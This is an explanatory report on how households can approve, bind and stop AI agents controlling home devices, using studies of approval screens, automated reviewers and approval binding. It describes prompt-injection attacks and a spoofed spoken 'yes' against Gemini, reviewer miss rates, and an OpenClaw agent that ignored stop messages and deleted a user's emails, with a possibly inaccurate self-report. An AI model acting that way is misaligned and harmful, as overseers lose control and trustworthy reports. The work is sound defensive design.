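Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak because only 20 people used each screen. The adjusted difference between the ledger and the full log was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps with either screen.

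People took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Ten ledger screens a day would take Daniel five and a half minutes. He would also see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did. People soon learn to look for trouble when half of all requests are bad. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

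*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice a problem without being asked to judge a particular action. In the study, 303 people did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. The researchers then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

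With a single notice at the start, 8.6 per cent of participants noticed a problem. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 per cent. Only 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack. The exact rates call for some caution because the paper reports three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also did not measure what people would have approved.

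Alerts that interrupted people helped most when the problem was easy to check. With the alert, the share who noticed the attack rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent for web searches, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email. But some people who missed the attack said the alerts made them trust the system more.

A useful warning for Ruth would therefore include something she can check immediately. If she knows that Martin is standing at the front, she can easily check a prompt like "Unlock the back door?" A warning like "This action may carry risks" includes nothing she can check and might even reassure her.

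### Letting software review the action first

The reviewer in auto mode works in two stages. The first quickly answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about what the first flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic says this prevents the agent's explanations from leading the reviewer to a bad decision and stops text planted in a file or web page from reaching the reviewer.

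In tests of an earlier version, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

When the reviewer let a harmful action through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A home assistant's reviewer could easily make the same mistake. If Ruth says "Get the house ready for Martin", it might count that as permission to leave the front door unlocked. It might also treat Ella's words as the user's, since it judges consent from the words unless the hub tells it who spoke.

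Anthropic also reports better results for auto mode in real use. Among coding sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may do different kinds of work.

There is still little independent evidence about auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear, and Yan notes that automated review missed some of the agent's escalations. After Trajectory Labs reported no successful injections in auto mode, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode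 on every plan, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A reviewer stops more harmful commands if it can block them itself than if it only refers them to a person. In Yan's study, the model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If the reviewer had only passed its 937 objections to the 1,053 testers, and they had answered as they did in their own study, they would have stopped 137 commands. Reaching the total of 943 requires a reviewer that can block a command even if the person would have approved it. An objection might make people more careful, but three-quarters of those shown the interrupting alert in Li and colleagues' study were still unaware of a problem.

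Claude Code lets the user override some blocks but not others. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission to go ahead, but the reviewer should never approve sending secrets outside, even if the user agrees. Ruth and Daniel could treat unlocking the door the same way as sending secrets. The hub would refuse any unlocking command the reviewer rejects, and anyone who wants the door open would use the lock's own app or the handle. When the reviewer is wrong, they would have to take a short walk.

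Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. This is consistent with the testers' poor results, because most people who click through prompts aren't reviewing them carefully. An automated reviewer is a sensible first check on a home's many minor actions, but a home whose reviewer misses one dangerous command in ten still needs the fixed limits on doors and heaters.

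### Fewer questions, or one question about the plan

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Asking the user fewer questions seems likely to help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) supports this with a simulation in which more questions improve oversight up to a point and then make it worse. The simulation used 125 coding actions and no human reviewers, so it shows only what would happen if people tire as it assumes.

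The experiments with people give less support. In Yan's study, participants who answered 18 prompts blocked at least as much overreach as those who answered 10 or 11, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's study, testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Cutting the number of prompts may keep Ruth from getting worse at spotting harmful actions, but it won't make her good at it.

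Limiting approval requests may still deny attackers an opportunity. Injected text could make the assistant ask Ruth about a dozen lamps before it asks about the door, so that by then she is saying yes by reflex. The hub could allow the assistant only a few requests an hour and refuse any beyond that. If it ran the extra actions without asking, an attacker could bypass approval by sending enough requests to exceed the limit.

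An assistant can also reduce the number of decisions by asking the user to approve a whole plan at once. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to get the house ready for Martin, and it proposes to heat the guest room at six, send him directions, and unlock the front door at seven. She can see how the steps fit together and cross out the last one. If the assistant had asked about each step separately, the request to unlock the door might have come while she was distracted by a phone call.

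However, if the assistant reads a stranger's message before making the plan, it may include a step the stranger asked for among the sensible ones. The plan may also leave out important details, such as how long the door will stay unlocked. And Ruth's approval doesn't restrict the assistant to the plan unless software outside the model enforces it. For the door, she would do better to approve the plan first and then confirm the unlocking when Martin arrives. People may not mind the extra step. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

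Refusals need as much thought as approvals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. If Ruth refuses a request to unlock the front door, the assistant might offer to unlock the garage, which leads into the kitchen. She may have meant "not that door" or "don't let anyone in". The request should offer both answers, and the hub should apply the second to every door and window.

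### Spoken approval at home

None of these studies tested spoken requests. Their participants worked at screens, where they could reread a request or open the evidence. Ruth hears the question once, over the extractor fan, while doing something else. A 25-word sentence takes about ten seconds to say, so a full log would be too long to read aloud, and even the ledger's summary would have to be cut to something like "Unlock the back door for someone who messaged at four o'clock?"

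People may catch more or fewer harmful actions when they give approval aloud at home. They answer "yes" almost automatically in conversation, perhaps more readily than they click a button. But Ruth knows her house far better than a hired tester knows a practice project, she can look out of the window, and she has her own belongings to lose. The coding figures don't show which effect is larger.

A good trial would place assistants in real homes for several weeks and have them occasionally ask for approval of a wrong action, such as unlocking the back door when the visitor is at the front. The lock would be disconnected from the test so that approving the request could not open the door. The trial would compare spoken requests with requests on a phone, and count both the wrong actions people approved and the right ones they refused. With one planted request per home, it would need about 200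 homes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 14 per cent from one of 25 per cent.

Until someone runs that trial, Ruth and Daniel could test each other. About once a month, each could have the hub send the other a false request. They would agree to the test in advance but get no warning on the day. A dozen answers each wouldn't give a precise rate, but if either of them approves most of the false requests, the household should change the rule for the door from "ask" to "never".

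## How is an approval tied to the exact action it permits?

Suppose Ruth reads every request carefully and approves only what she wants. This protects the household only if the action that runs matches the one she saw in every respect that could have changed her answer. *Binding* means tying an approval to one exact action, including its arguments, target and time. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, add that a hijacked assistant must be unable to produce the approval itself. They compare an assistant that can do so to a fake website that collects both a password and a one-time code, where the second check adds no protection because the thief gets both.

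### An approval record for the courier

At 2 pm a courier rings while Ruth is upstairs. She asks the assistant to unlock the front door once so he can leave a parcel in the hall. The household's rule for unlocking is "ask", so the hub creates a record of the proposed action. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) recommends most of the fields below.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | The kitchen assistant, acting for Ruth |
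| Approver | Ruth |
| Target | Lock 7F2C, which Daniel named "Front door" |
| Operation | Unlock |
| Arguments | Lock again after 60 seconds |
| Device state | The door is locked and the alarm is off |
| Expiry | 2.02 pm |
| Number of uses | One |
| One-time value | A new random number |
| Signature | Made by Ruth's phone over all the other fields |

Software cannot check the condition "for the courier", because the lock cannot identify who is on the step. The two-minute limit and the single use are a rough substitute, so Ruth still has to look out of the window to check who is there.

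The device state should include only facts that might change her answer. If the alarm goes off, for example, the hub should ask again. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that similarly compares each action with a trusted snapshot of its target before letting it run.

The record is used in five steps:

1. The hub takes the assistant's tool call, replaces "front door" with the lock's number, fills in any default values and stores the record.
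2. The hub writes a question from the stored record and sends it straight to Ruth's phone: "Unlock the front door once, for 60 seconds, before 2.02 pm?"
3. Ruth approves with her fingerprint, and her phone signs.
4. Just before acting, the hub compares the command with the record and reads the state of the door and the alarm again. It also checks the signature, the time, the number of uses and the household's current rules.
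5. The hub marks the approval as used and sends the command to the lock.

Checking that the approval is unused and marking it as used have to be a single step. Otherwise, two copies of the command could arrive together and both pass the check. If the power fails before the hub sends the command, Ruth has to approve again.

Ruth's phone doesn't sign the record itself but a short hash of it, called a digest:

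digest = H(record)

The function H gives a completely different digest if even one field changes. The hub must first write the record in a standard form so that the same action always gives the same digest. It must also keep the fields separate. If it ran them together, door 1 with 12 uses and door 11 with 2 uses would both become "112", and a signature for one would also be valid for the other.

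Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, that works much like this hub. It runs the stored action instead of whatever the agent sends after the approval, and if the agent sends different arguments, it refuses. In Ruth's case, a hub with these checks would respond to later changes as follows:

| Change after Ruth approves | Response |
|---|---|
| The command names the back door | Refuse, because the target is different |
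| The door would stay unlocked for an hour | Refuse, because the argument is different |
| The command arrives at 2.30 pm | Refuse, because the approval has expired |
| A second courier rings at 2.01 pm | Refuse, because Ruth approved one use |
| The alarm goes off | Ask again |
| Daniel changes the rule for the door to "never" | Refuse, although the signature is still valid |
| The assistant rewords its reason for asking | Unlock, because the reason isn't part of the action |

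Kodathala and colleagues tested four kinds of change made after approval, including swapped arguments and a reused approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and none succeeded against ASU. As with HearthNet's leases, the test mainly confirms that the researchers built the comparison correctly.

### Comparing at the last moment

Kumar found that some released agent products could run a different action from the one a person had approved. His main fix is to show the person the complete action, then compare it with the actual action immediately before that action runs.

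An approval prompt can be incomplete even when no one means to deceive the user. Suppose Ruth approves "Heat the guest room to 21 degrees", and the heater's software then adds its default running time of eight hours, the most important detail, which she never saw. The hub therefore has to fill in defaults before it asks for approval, and check that the command still matches what she approved after the last step that could alter it. Checking only a request number isn't enough, because the arguments stored under that number might have changed.

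In the cases Kumar tested, the repair blocked the wrong action and still let the approved one run. He chose four products for their different designs, so the results don't show how common the fault is. He worked alone, nobody had independently repeated the work, and none of his tests involved a home device.

A simpler defence is to stop anyone except the approver from editing a request while it is pending. This worked in one of Kumar's tests, but some edits are legitimate. If Ruth tells the assistant that the courier is at the side door after all, the request should change, and she should get a new approval question.

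Kumar's advice on testing would also suit a smart-home developer. An approved action should run if it is unchanged and need a new approval if it has changed. A refused action should not run, and neither should one whose approval has expired or already been used. The tester has to check what the device received, because a message such as "request approved" doesn't show which door opened.

### Who writes the question

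Even if the hub does all this correctly, Ruth could approve the wrong action if the assistant writes the question. The assistant might describe a command for the back door as "Let the courier in". Ruth would agree, and the hub would run the command it had stored. A hijacked assistant could also report a "yes" that Ruth never gave if it collects her answer.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how the wording of an approval request affects attacks, using 609 pairs that each combined an ordinary office task with an attack. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's action but claimed to be doing the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3 per cent when the gateway wrote it. The attacks that succeeded with the gateway's description all used actions that the rules allowed without asking for approval.

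The approver in this test was a program that compared the description with the task, so the 3 per cent result shows only that the gateway's description contained the necessary facts. People often miss facts in front of them, as the earlier experiments showed. Another simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever one appeared. The gateway's description made no difference while the explanation was also on the screen, and attacks again succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5 per cent.

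These results support leaving the assistant's explanation off Ruth's phone. As a compromise, ASU keeps the explanation behind an extra tap and labels it as untrusted, since it can occasionally help someone spot a misunderstanding.

Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They caught 30 per cent of attacks when given the agent's description and 98 per cent when given the gateway's. With the gateway's description, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, mostly because of a fault in the test material. A household that uses an automated reviewer should therefore give it the hub's record as well.

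When the hub writes its approval question, it should take the name "Front door" from the list that Daniel set up, so that the assistant can't rename a device. If a message has two recipients, the question should name both and point out anyone the household has never written to before.

The question doesn't have to go to a phone. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, asking on a second device gave no measurable benefit over having trusted software display the question on the agent's own computer. So a panel on the kitchen wall might be enough for the heater. But an attacker who took control of the computer behind the panel could approve anything, and anyone in the kitchen could tap the panel. For the front door, Ruth's phone also checks who is answering.

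### What payment law requires

Banks in the European Union already have to bind approvals in this way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who makes an online payment normally has to give two kinds of proof, such as a PIN and possession of a phone. The proof produces an authentication code, and the regulation sets these conditions:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
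- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either makes the code invalid.
- The bank accepts the code only once.
- The bank protects the information on the screen from tampering, from the moment it creates the code until it uses it.

For Ruth's door, the lock corresponds to the payee and the 60 seconds to the amount. The payee and amount describe most of what matters about a payment, but a door command also depends on the state of the house, and a message depends on what it says. A home system that copied the law's two fields would therefore tie the approval to too few details of the action.

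The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. According to the European Banking Authority, the bank doesn't have to calculate the code on the payer's own device. A smart-home rule could likewise state what the approval must cover and let makers choose the technology. The EU is replacing the law behind this regulation, but according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), most of the new provisions are expected to apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

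### What a passkey signature leaves out

If the hub uses the record's digest as the passkey challenge, Ruth's signature is valid only for that record. The random number in the record makes each challenge different.

But the phone doesn't translate the digest back into words. In the sign-in example in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the passkey standard, the user sees a choice of accounts and some information about the requesting site. Ruth's fingerprint prompt might therefore show only her name and the hub's address. The description of the door is on the page behind the prompt, and the signature can't show whether that description was accurate. An attacker who controlled the page could display "front door" while her phone signed the digest for the back door.

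Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with a program that searches for possible attacks on a protocol. The program confirmed that each action needs a matching approval if the page behaves as designed, the person bases their decision on the trusted description, and only the real owner can register the first passkey. Dropping any one of these assumptions made an attack possible.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) ties an approval to a specific payment. The browser itself displays the payee and the amount, and includes them in the data that the passkey signs. A malicious website can't skip or alter this display. The FIDO Alliance says a bank can then be confident that the customer saw the details and agreed to them. The specification is still a draft and covers only payments, so a lock maker can't use it to display "Unlock the front door once". Until phones offer something similar for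 devices, the household has to trust the hub's app to show the correct action.

### The trouble with a spoken "yes"

Unlike Ruth's signature, which at least contains a digest of the action, a spoken "yes" doesn't record the question it answers. If the assistant asks Ruth whether to unlock the back door just as Daniel asks whether she wants tea, her "yes" could answer either question. Software has to work out from the conversation which one she meant.

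SafeBreach, a security firm that took part in the calendar study, found that attackers could exploit this weakness in Gemini's voice assistant through message notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (3 June 2026) reports that an attacker could make Gemini's check treat a user's "yes" as the answer to a different question from the one the user meant to answer. Gemini could then operate home devices without the user's real agreement. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* notes that this was especially worrying when people used the assistant hands-free, such as while driving.

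SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. The underlying weakness remains, because a classifier can filter out suspicious text but doesn't tie a user's "yes" to a specific question. SafeBreach published demonstrations instead of success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attacks were.

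SafeBreach's advice to designers is to track every channel through which the assistant communicates with the user. For a spoken approval at home, the hub could take over the exchange:

1. The hub pauses everything else the assistant is saying or displaying.
2. It reads out a question in fixed wording, based on the stored record.
3. It accepts an answer for only a few seconds and attaches it to that record.
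4. It asks Ruth to name the action, such as "unlock the front door", and treats a bare "yes" as no answer.

If Ruth has to name the action in her answer, she is much less likely to approve it by accident, and the recording of her answer includes part of the question. The recording doesn't prove that Ruth was speaking, since someone could say the same words in a clone of her voice. A spoken answer is therefore enough for changing the living room temperature, but unlocking the front door requires approval on her phone.

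### Approving a whole plan

The plan for Martin's arrival includes heating, directions and unlocking. To tie Ruth's approval to that exact plan, the hub can put all the steps into one record and have her phone sign a digest of it. If the assistant later adds a step, swaps the room or changes the order, the plan no longer matches the signed digest.

EU payment law has a similar rule for batches. When a customer approves several payments together, the authentication code has to be specific to the total amount and the named payees. As worded, the rule doesn't fix how much each payee gets. Likewise, if Ruth approved four hours of heating shared between two rooms, the assistant could heat either room for all four hours, so she should approve a limit for each room.

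Some details don't exist when Ruth approves the plan. If the assistant hasn't written the directions for Martin yet, the record can specify the recipient but not the words. ASU lets an approval cover variable text up to a maximum length, but even a short message can contain the door code. The hub should show Ruth the finished message before sending it, or use directions she wrote herself.

A step can also become harmful because of what happened before it, as when the file in Hossain and colleagues' study turned out to contain raw invoices. In a separate test, the monitor behind their approval screen caught 89.2 per cent of 120 points at which a workflow was about to break the user's instructions. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5 per cent. The monitor reports missing evidence separately from a violation, and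 the researchers had it block both. If the hub can't establish what is in the file for Martin, it shouldn't treat Ruth's approval of the plan as covering that file.

### Approving a routine

A routine repeats, so a single-use approval doesn't suit it. Payment law has some useful models for approving repeated actions. A bank must require full proof when a customer sets up or changes a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, but it can skip the proof for later payments in the series. It can do the same for payees on a trusted list, as long as the customer gives full proof whenever the list changes. It can also skip the proof for online payments of at most €30 each if either their total since the last proof is at most €100 or there have been no more than five in a row.

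Kodathala and colleagues use similar limits in ASU. When a user ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds a wider permission from the action on the screen, and the user's signature covers the permission's limits as well as the action. The amount can vary up to a cap, but the recipient and account must stay the same. The permission has a maximum number of uses and an expiry, and it works for only one tool in one session. A household routine has to outlast a session, so its other limits need to be tighter.

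Suppose Ruth wants the living room warm on weekday mornings. Her approval could set these terms:

| Part of the routine | Fixed or variable |
|---|---|
| Device | Fixed: the living-room heater |
| Operation | Fixed: heat to a target temperature, then switch off |
| Temperature | 18 to 21 degrees, depending on the weather forecast |
| Start | Between 6 and 7 am, Monday to Friday |
| Running time | At most 90 minutes |
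| Number of uses | Once a day |
| End of the approval | 31 March |

The hub should ask again if the assistant requests anything outside these terms, if someone replaces the heater, or if the approval has expired. It should also ask if the house is empty, because Ruth assumed somebody would be there when she agreed to the routine. The hub can't detect that someone has moved the heater next to a curtain, so an end date is useful even when nothing seems to have changed, because it makes Ruth look at the arrangement again.

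Several routines, each approved separately, can have a combined effect that nobody approved. ASU's default rules therefore count a user's actions together and require a new approval after five actions other than reading, or $200 of spending, within ten minutes, regardless of earlier permissions. A home could use a similar count for heaters, so that three routines don't switch on three heaters at once.

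A routine is a bad idea for the front door. If the courier comes every Tuesday and Ruth approves a routine that allows unlocking between two and four, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can unlock the door during those two hours each week without further approval from her. Approving each unlocking separately closes that gap and takes Ruth only one tap each Tuesday.

Permission to start an action can expire without stopping the action. If permission to start the heater expires at seven, a run that begins at 6.59 is valid and can continue after seven. The record therefore needs to limit both when the action may begin and how long it may last, such as the 90 minutes in Ruth's routine.

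## How can a person stop an assistant that is already acting?

A time limit ends a heating run even if nobody is watching, but when an assistant does something its user never planned for, somebody has to notice and stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found that she couldn't use her phone to stop her assistant. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a small computer in her home and took requests through a chat app.

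### The inbox that kept emptying

According to Yue's posts, which Willison reproduced, she asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Then it began deleting messages. A screenshot shows that she asked what was going on at 6.00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep.

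Yue ran to the computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. That figure comes from the agent, and language models can misreport what they have done.

The agent also said that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but Yue says the instruction got lost. The same request had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that everything an agent reads takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. When the window fills up, the software compresses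 the older text, which can lose details. Yue's explanation is more convincing than the agent's because she had just repeated the instruction when she asked whether the agent remembered it, so its answer doesn't show that the instruction was still there during the deletions.

The agent then saved Yue's rule in a memory file, where it should survive compaction. But a saved rule is still only text for the model to follow, and no software outside the model required Yue's approval for the deletions. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily enforced.

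### Why a chat message can fail to stop the work

According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as a built-in command, but she had used other words. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages, so the change was probably a response to her case. A stop phrase still works only if it is the whole message. "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the phrases in the notes, so it might still go to the model as ordinary text.

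OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains what happens to ordinary text in a later version of the software, which may differ from the one Yue used. Suppose Ruth's assistant works the same way and is sending out a batch of messages when she types "Please don't send any more of those":

1. The program puts her message in a queue. Any tool call that is already running continues to the end.
2. If the model asked for several calls one after another, the program skips the ones that haven't started. If it asked for them all at once, they all finish.
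3. The program adds Ruth's message to the conversation and runs the model again.
4. The model works out what she means and decides what to do next.

Ruth may wait a long time for step 3, because by default OpenClaw queues her message until the running tool finishes. In step 4, the model might interpret "those" as only the messages to Martin and carry on with the rest. Injected text that has hijacked the assistant can also include an instruction to ignore requests to stop. In a long job, a later compaction could lose Ruth's "don't send any more", just as Yue's instruction was lost.

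These steps describe OpenClaw's default mode. In two other modes, new messages wait until the whole job ends, and in a fourth, any new message aborts the job. OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language doesn't confirm that anything has stopped. The command "/stop" cancels the work without going through the model and reports whether the cancellation succeeded.

### Stopping outside the model

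A stop can take effect in several places, and each one leaves something out:

| Where the stop takes effect | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through a chat message | Whatever the model decides to drop | Everything, if the model ignores the message |
| The agent program | That agent's running and waiting work | Commands it has already passed to a device or online service |
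| The tool gateway or home hub | All later commands that pass through it | Devices that are already running, and apps that bypass it |
| The device | That device | Everything else |

Yue's solution belongs in the second row. It worked because her agent was issuing commands one at a time from a computer she could reach. If the agent had sent the mail service a single instruction to delete all emails from before a certain date, the service could have finished deleting them after she stopped the agent.

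For Ruth and Daniel, the best place for a general stop is the hub, with a physical button in the kitchen and an on-screen button on each adult's phone. The hub could keep a *stop number*, which goes up by one whenever somebody presses a button. It would record the current number with each request from the household and refuse any command that belongs to a request with an older number. Suppose the number is 12 when Ruth asks the assistant to get the house ready for Martin. If she then presses stop, the number becomes 13, and the hub refuses any later command from that job, whichever agent sends it. The hub has to keep these records itself, because a hijacked assistant could label its command with a 13.

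### How much happens before the stop takes effect

Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second, and Ruth needs 40 seconds to reach the computer. By the time she gets there, it has deleted another 200:

further deletions = deletions per second × seconds until the stop = 5 × 40 = 200

The rate is invented, since Yue didn't publish one. A stop button on Ruth's phone that took two seconds to work would reduce the 200 to 10.

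The loss is larger if she first tries to reason with the agent. If Ruth spent three minutes sending messages, as Yue did, and then 40 seconds running, the agent would have 220 seconds and delete 1,100 emails. The household can reduce this by limiting the rate. It can also have the mail tool hold each deletion for a while before carrying it out. If T is the time from the first deletion request to the stop, and D is how long the tool holds each deletion, then

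completed deletions = rate × max(0, T − D)

| Limit on the mail tool | Emails deleted in 220 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 1,100 |
| Ten deletions a minute | About 37 |
| Hold each deletion for one minute | 800 |
| Hold each deletion for five minutes | 0 |
| Ten a minute, each held for one minute | About 27 |

Holding deletions helps only if somebody notices in time and the stop also cancels the deletions still waiting. If Ruth is asleep, the hold only delays the damage by five minutes. The rate limit still helps her, because the agent can delete only 600 emails an hour instead of 18,000.

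The limit has to count emails rather than commands. A limit of ten commands a minute would have allowed the agent to trash everything older than 15 February, because that took only one command.

The same delay works for outgoing messages, since few of Ruth's messages would suffer from being sent a minute late. A delay is impractical at the front door when a courier is waiting, and a rate limit does little there either. Yan points out that once an agent starts acting by itself, a person may step in too late. For the door, the household has to rely mainly on the checks before the command runs.

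### What a full stop has to reach

When Ruth presses stop, the action she can see may be only part of the work:

| Type of work | Example | What happens if the stop misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | The heater is running | It stays on |
| Queued actions | Three messages are waiting to go out | Martin gets them a minute later |
| Helper agents | A second agent is operating the heater's phone app | It turns the heater back on |
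| Scheduled routines | The assistant has set the heating for six | The heater starts again in the morning |
| Automatic retries | The hub got no reply to "open window" | The window opens after Ruth has left the room |

OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that stopping a whole session cancels the waiting jobs before the running ones. If a running job were cancelled first, the queue could start the next job while the session was only partly stopped.

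According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat that started the work clears that chat's queues and cancels its active helper agents, including any started by other helpers. Some narrower cancel functions leave the helpers running. Even "/stop" doesn't end commands that the agent deliberately started as independent background work. OpenClaw reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats a partial stop as an error. Ruth needs her hub to report incomplete stops too, with a message such as "Stopped, but the window may still be moving." If it only said "OK", she might go back to the kitchen without checking the window.

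Restarting the computer is a poor substitute for a stop command. After a restart, OpenClaw can resume interrupted helpers once it has restored their permissions, but an explicit stop is final. If Ruth reboots the hub in a panic, an assistant that works this way may resume what it was doing.

HearthNet, the smart-home prototype described earlier, has a similar recovery feature. When a manager agent fails halfway through a job, the root agent can give the unfinished tasks to another manager with the right abilities, or queue them and retry at growing intervals. This is useful after a crash, but if Ruth switches off the phone that runs one of the managers to stop it, the root agent could treat this as a crash and pass the job on. HearthNet requires a new lease for each task that moves to another manager, so a designer could solve the problem by making the system refuse new leases for any job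 that a person has stopped.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Once the stop reaches a device, the device still has to halt safely. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately, without controlling how they come to rest.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
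- **Category 2** also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop under the standard has to be category 0 or 1. The standard is mainly for industrial machines, but the same choices arise at home. Suppose Ruth and Daniel buy a robot that carries things around the kitchen:

| Device | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holding a pan of hot soup | The arm may go limp and drop the pan | The robot lowers the pan to the worktop, then cuts power to its motors | The robot stands still and holds the pan |
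| Garage door on its way down | The motor loses power, and the door stays put only if its springs or brake hold it | The motor brings the door to a halt, then loses power | The door halts, and the motor is ready to reverse it |
| Fan heater | The element and the fan stop together, so the hot element cools slowly | The element turns off, the fan cools it for a minute, then everything turns off | The element turns off, but the heater can start again on command |

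A category 1 stop is usually best for the robot because nobody gets burned and the motors end up without power. A category 2 stop works if there is nowhere to put the pan, but it relies on the robot's controller to keep it still. If that controller is faulty or hijacked, the robot could move again, which may be worse than dropping the soup.

None of the three categories is enough when a garage door is closing on someone. The door has to reverse, because a stopped door can still pin the person under it.

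### A safe state for each device

The robot and the garage door show that "stop" needs a different meaning for each device. A *safe state* is the condition a device should take when a person stops it or when it loses contact with whatever controls it. These would be reasonable choices for Ruth and Daniel:

| Device | Safe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Front-door lock | Locked from outside once the door is shut, with a handle that always works from inside | A stop should neither let a burglar in nor trap the family |
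| Living-room heater | Off, except for its own frost protection | An empty house can still freeze |
| Hall camera | On or off as an adult last set it, with outside sharing off | This ends a leak without blinding the camera |
| Garage door | Still, or open if something is in the way | A moving door can crush someone |
| Motorised window | Still, until a person moves it | An automatic close could catch fingers |
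| Alarm | Armed or disarmed as an adult last set it | A burglar could otherwise use the stop to disarm it |
| Messaging account | Unsent messages kept as drafts | Ruth can check them later |

Some of these states need power, so pulling the plug does not work as a stop for every device. For example, installers call a lock *fail-safe* if it opens when the power fails and *fail-secure* if it stays shut. A fail-secure lock keeps burglars out during a power cut, but it could trap the family in a fire if the inside handle also needs electricity. A fail-safe lock lets them out but leaves the house open whenever somebody cuts the power. A fail-secure lock with an inside handle that works the bolt mechanically avoids both problems. Many battery-powered home locks leave the bolt where it is when they lose power, which is fine as long as they have such a handle.

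A stop can also do harm by cancelling too much. Suppose the hub unlocks the front door when the smoke alarm sounds, to let the fire brigade in. If Ruth presses stop because the assistant is behaving oddly, and this cancels every routine in the house, the door will stay locked if there is a fire that night. The household should therefore keep its emergency routines separate from the assistant and exclude them from the stop.

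If a person cuts power to the hub, a heater may keep following the last command it received, because the hub can no longer turn it off.

### Halting when contact is lost

To avoid this, the heater needs a *watchdog timer*, a countdown inside the device that the hub must keep resetting. For example, the hub could send the heater a signal every ten seconds, and the heater could turn itself off after 30 seconds without one. If the hub crashed or Ruth unplugged the hub, the heater would run for at most 30 more seconds. A lease for a device action gives similar protection if the device checks the lease while running and turns off when nobody renews it.

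HearthNet uses regular signals, called heartbeats, between its agents. The root agent marks a manager as unresponsive when it misses two in a row, with a default setting of 60 seconds. A message server also announces unexpected disconnections. But Zhan and colleagues use these signals to recover unfinished tasks, and their leases control whether a command may start. They don't describe a timer that turns off a device that is already running, so a heater in such a system would still need its own watchdog.

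Watchdogs also stop devices when nothing is wrong. If each signal has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the hub sends 8,640 a day, the number of false stops depends on how many missed signals in a row the heater tolerates:

| Missed signals before the heater stops | Approximate time between false stops |
|---|---|
| Two | A little over a day |
| Three | Four months |
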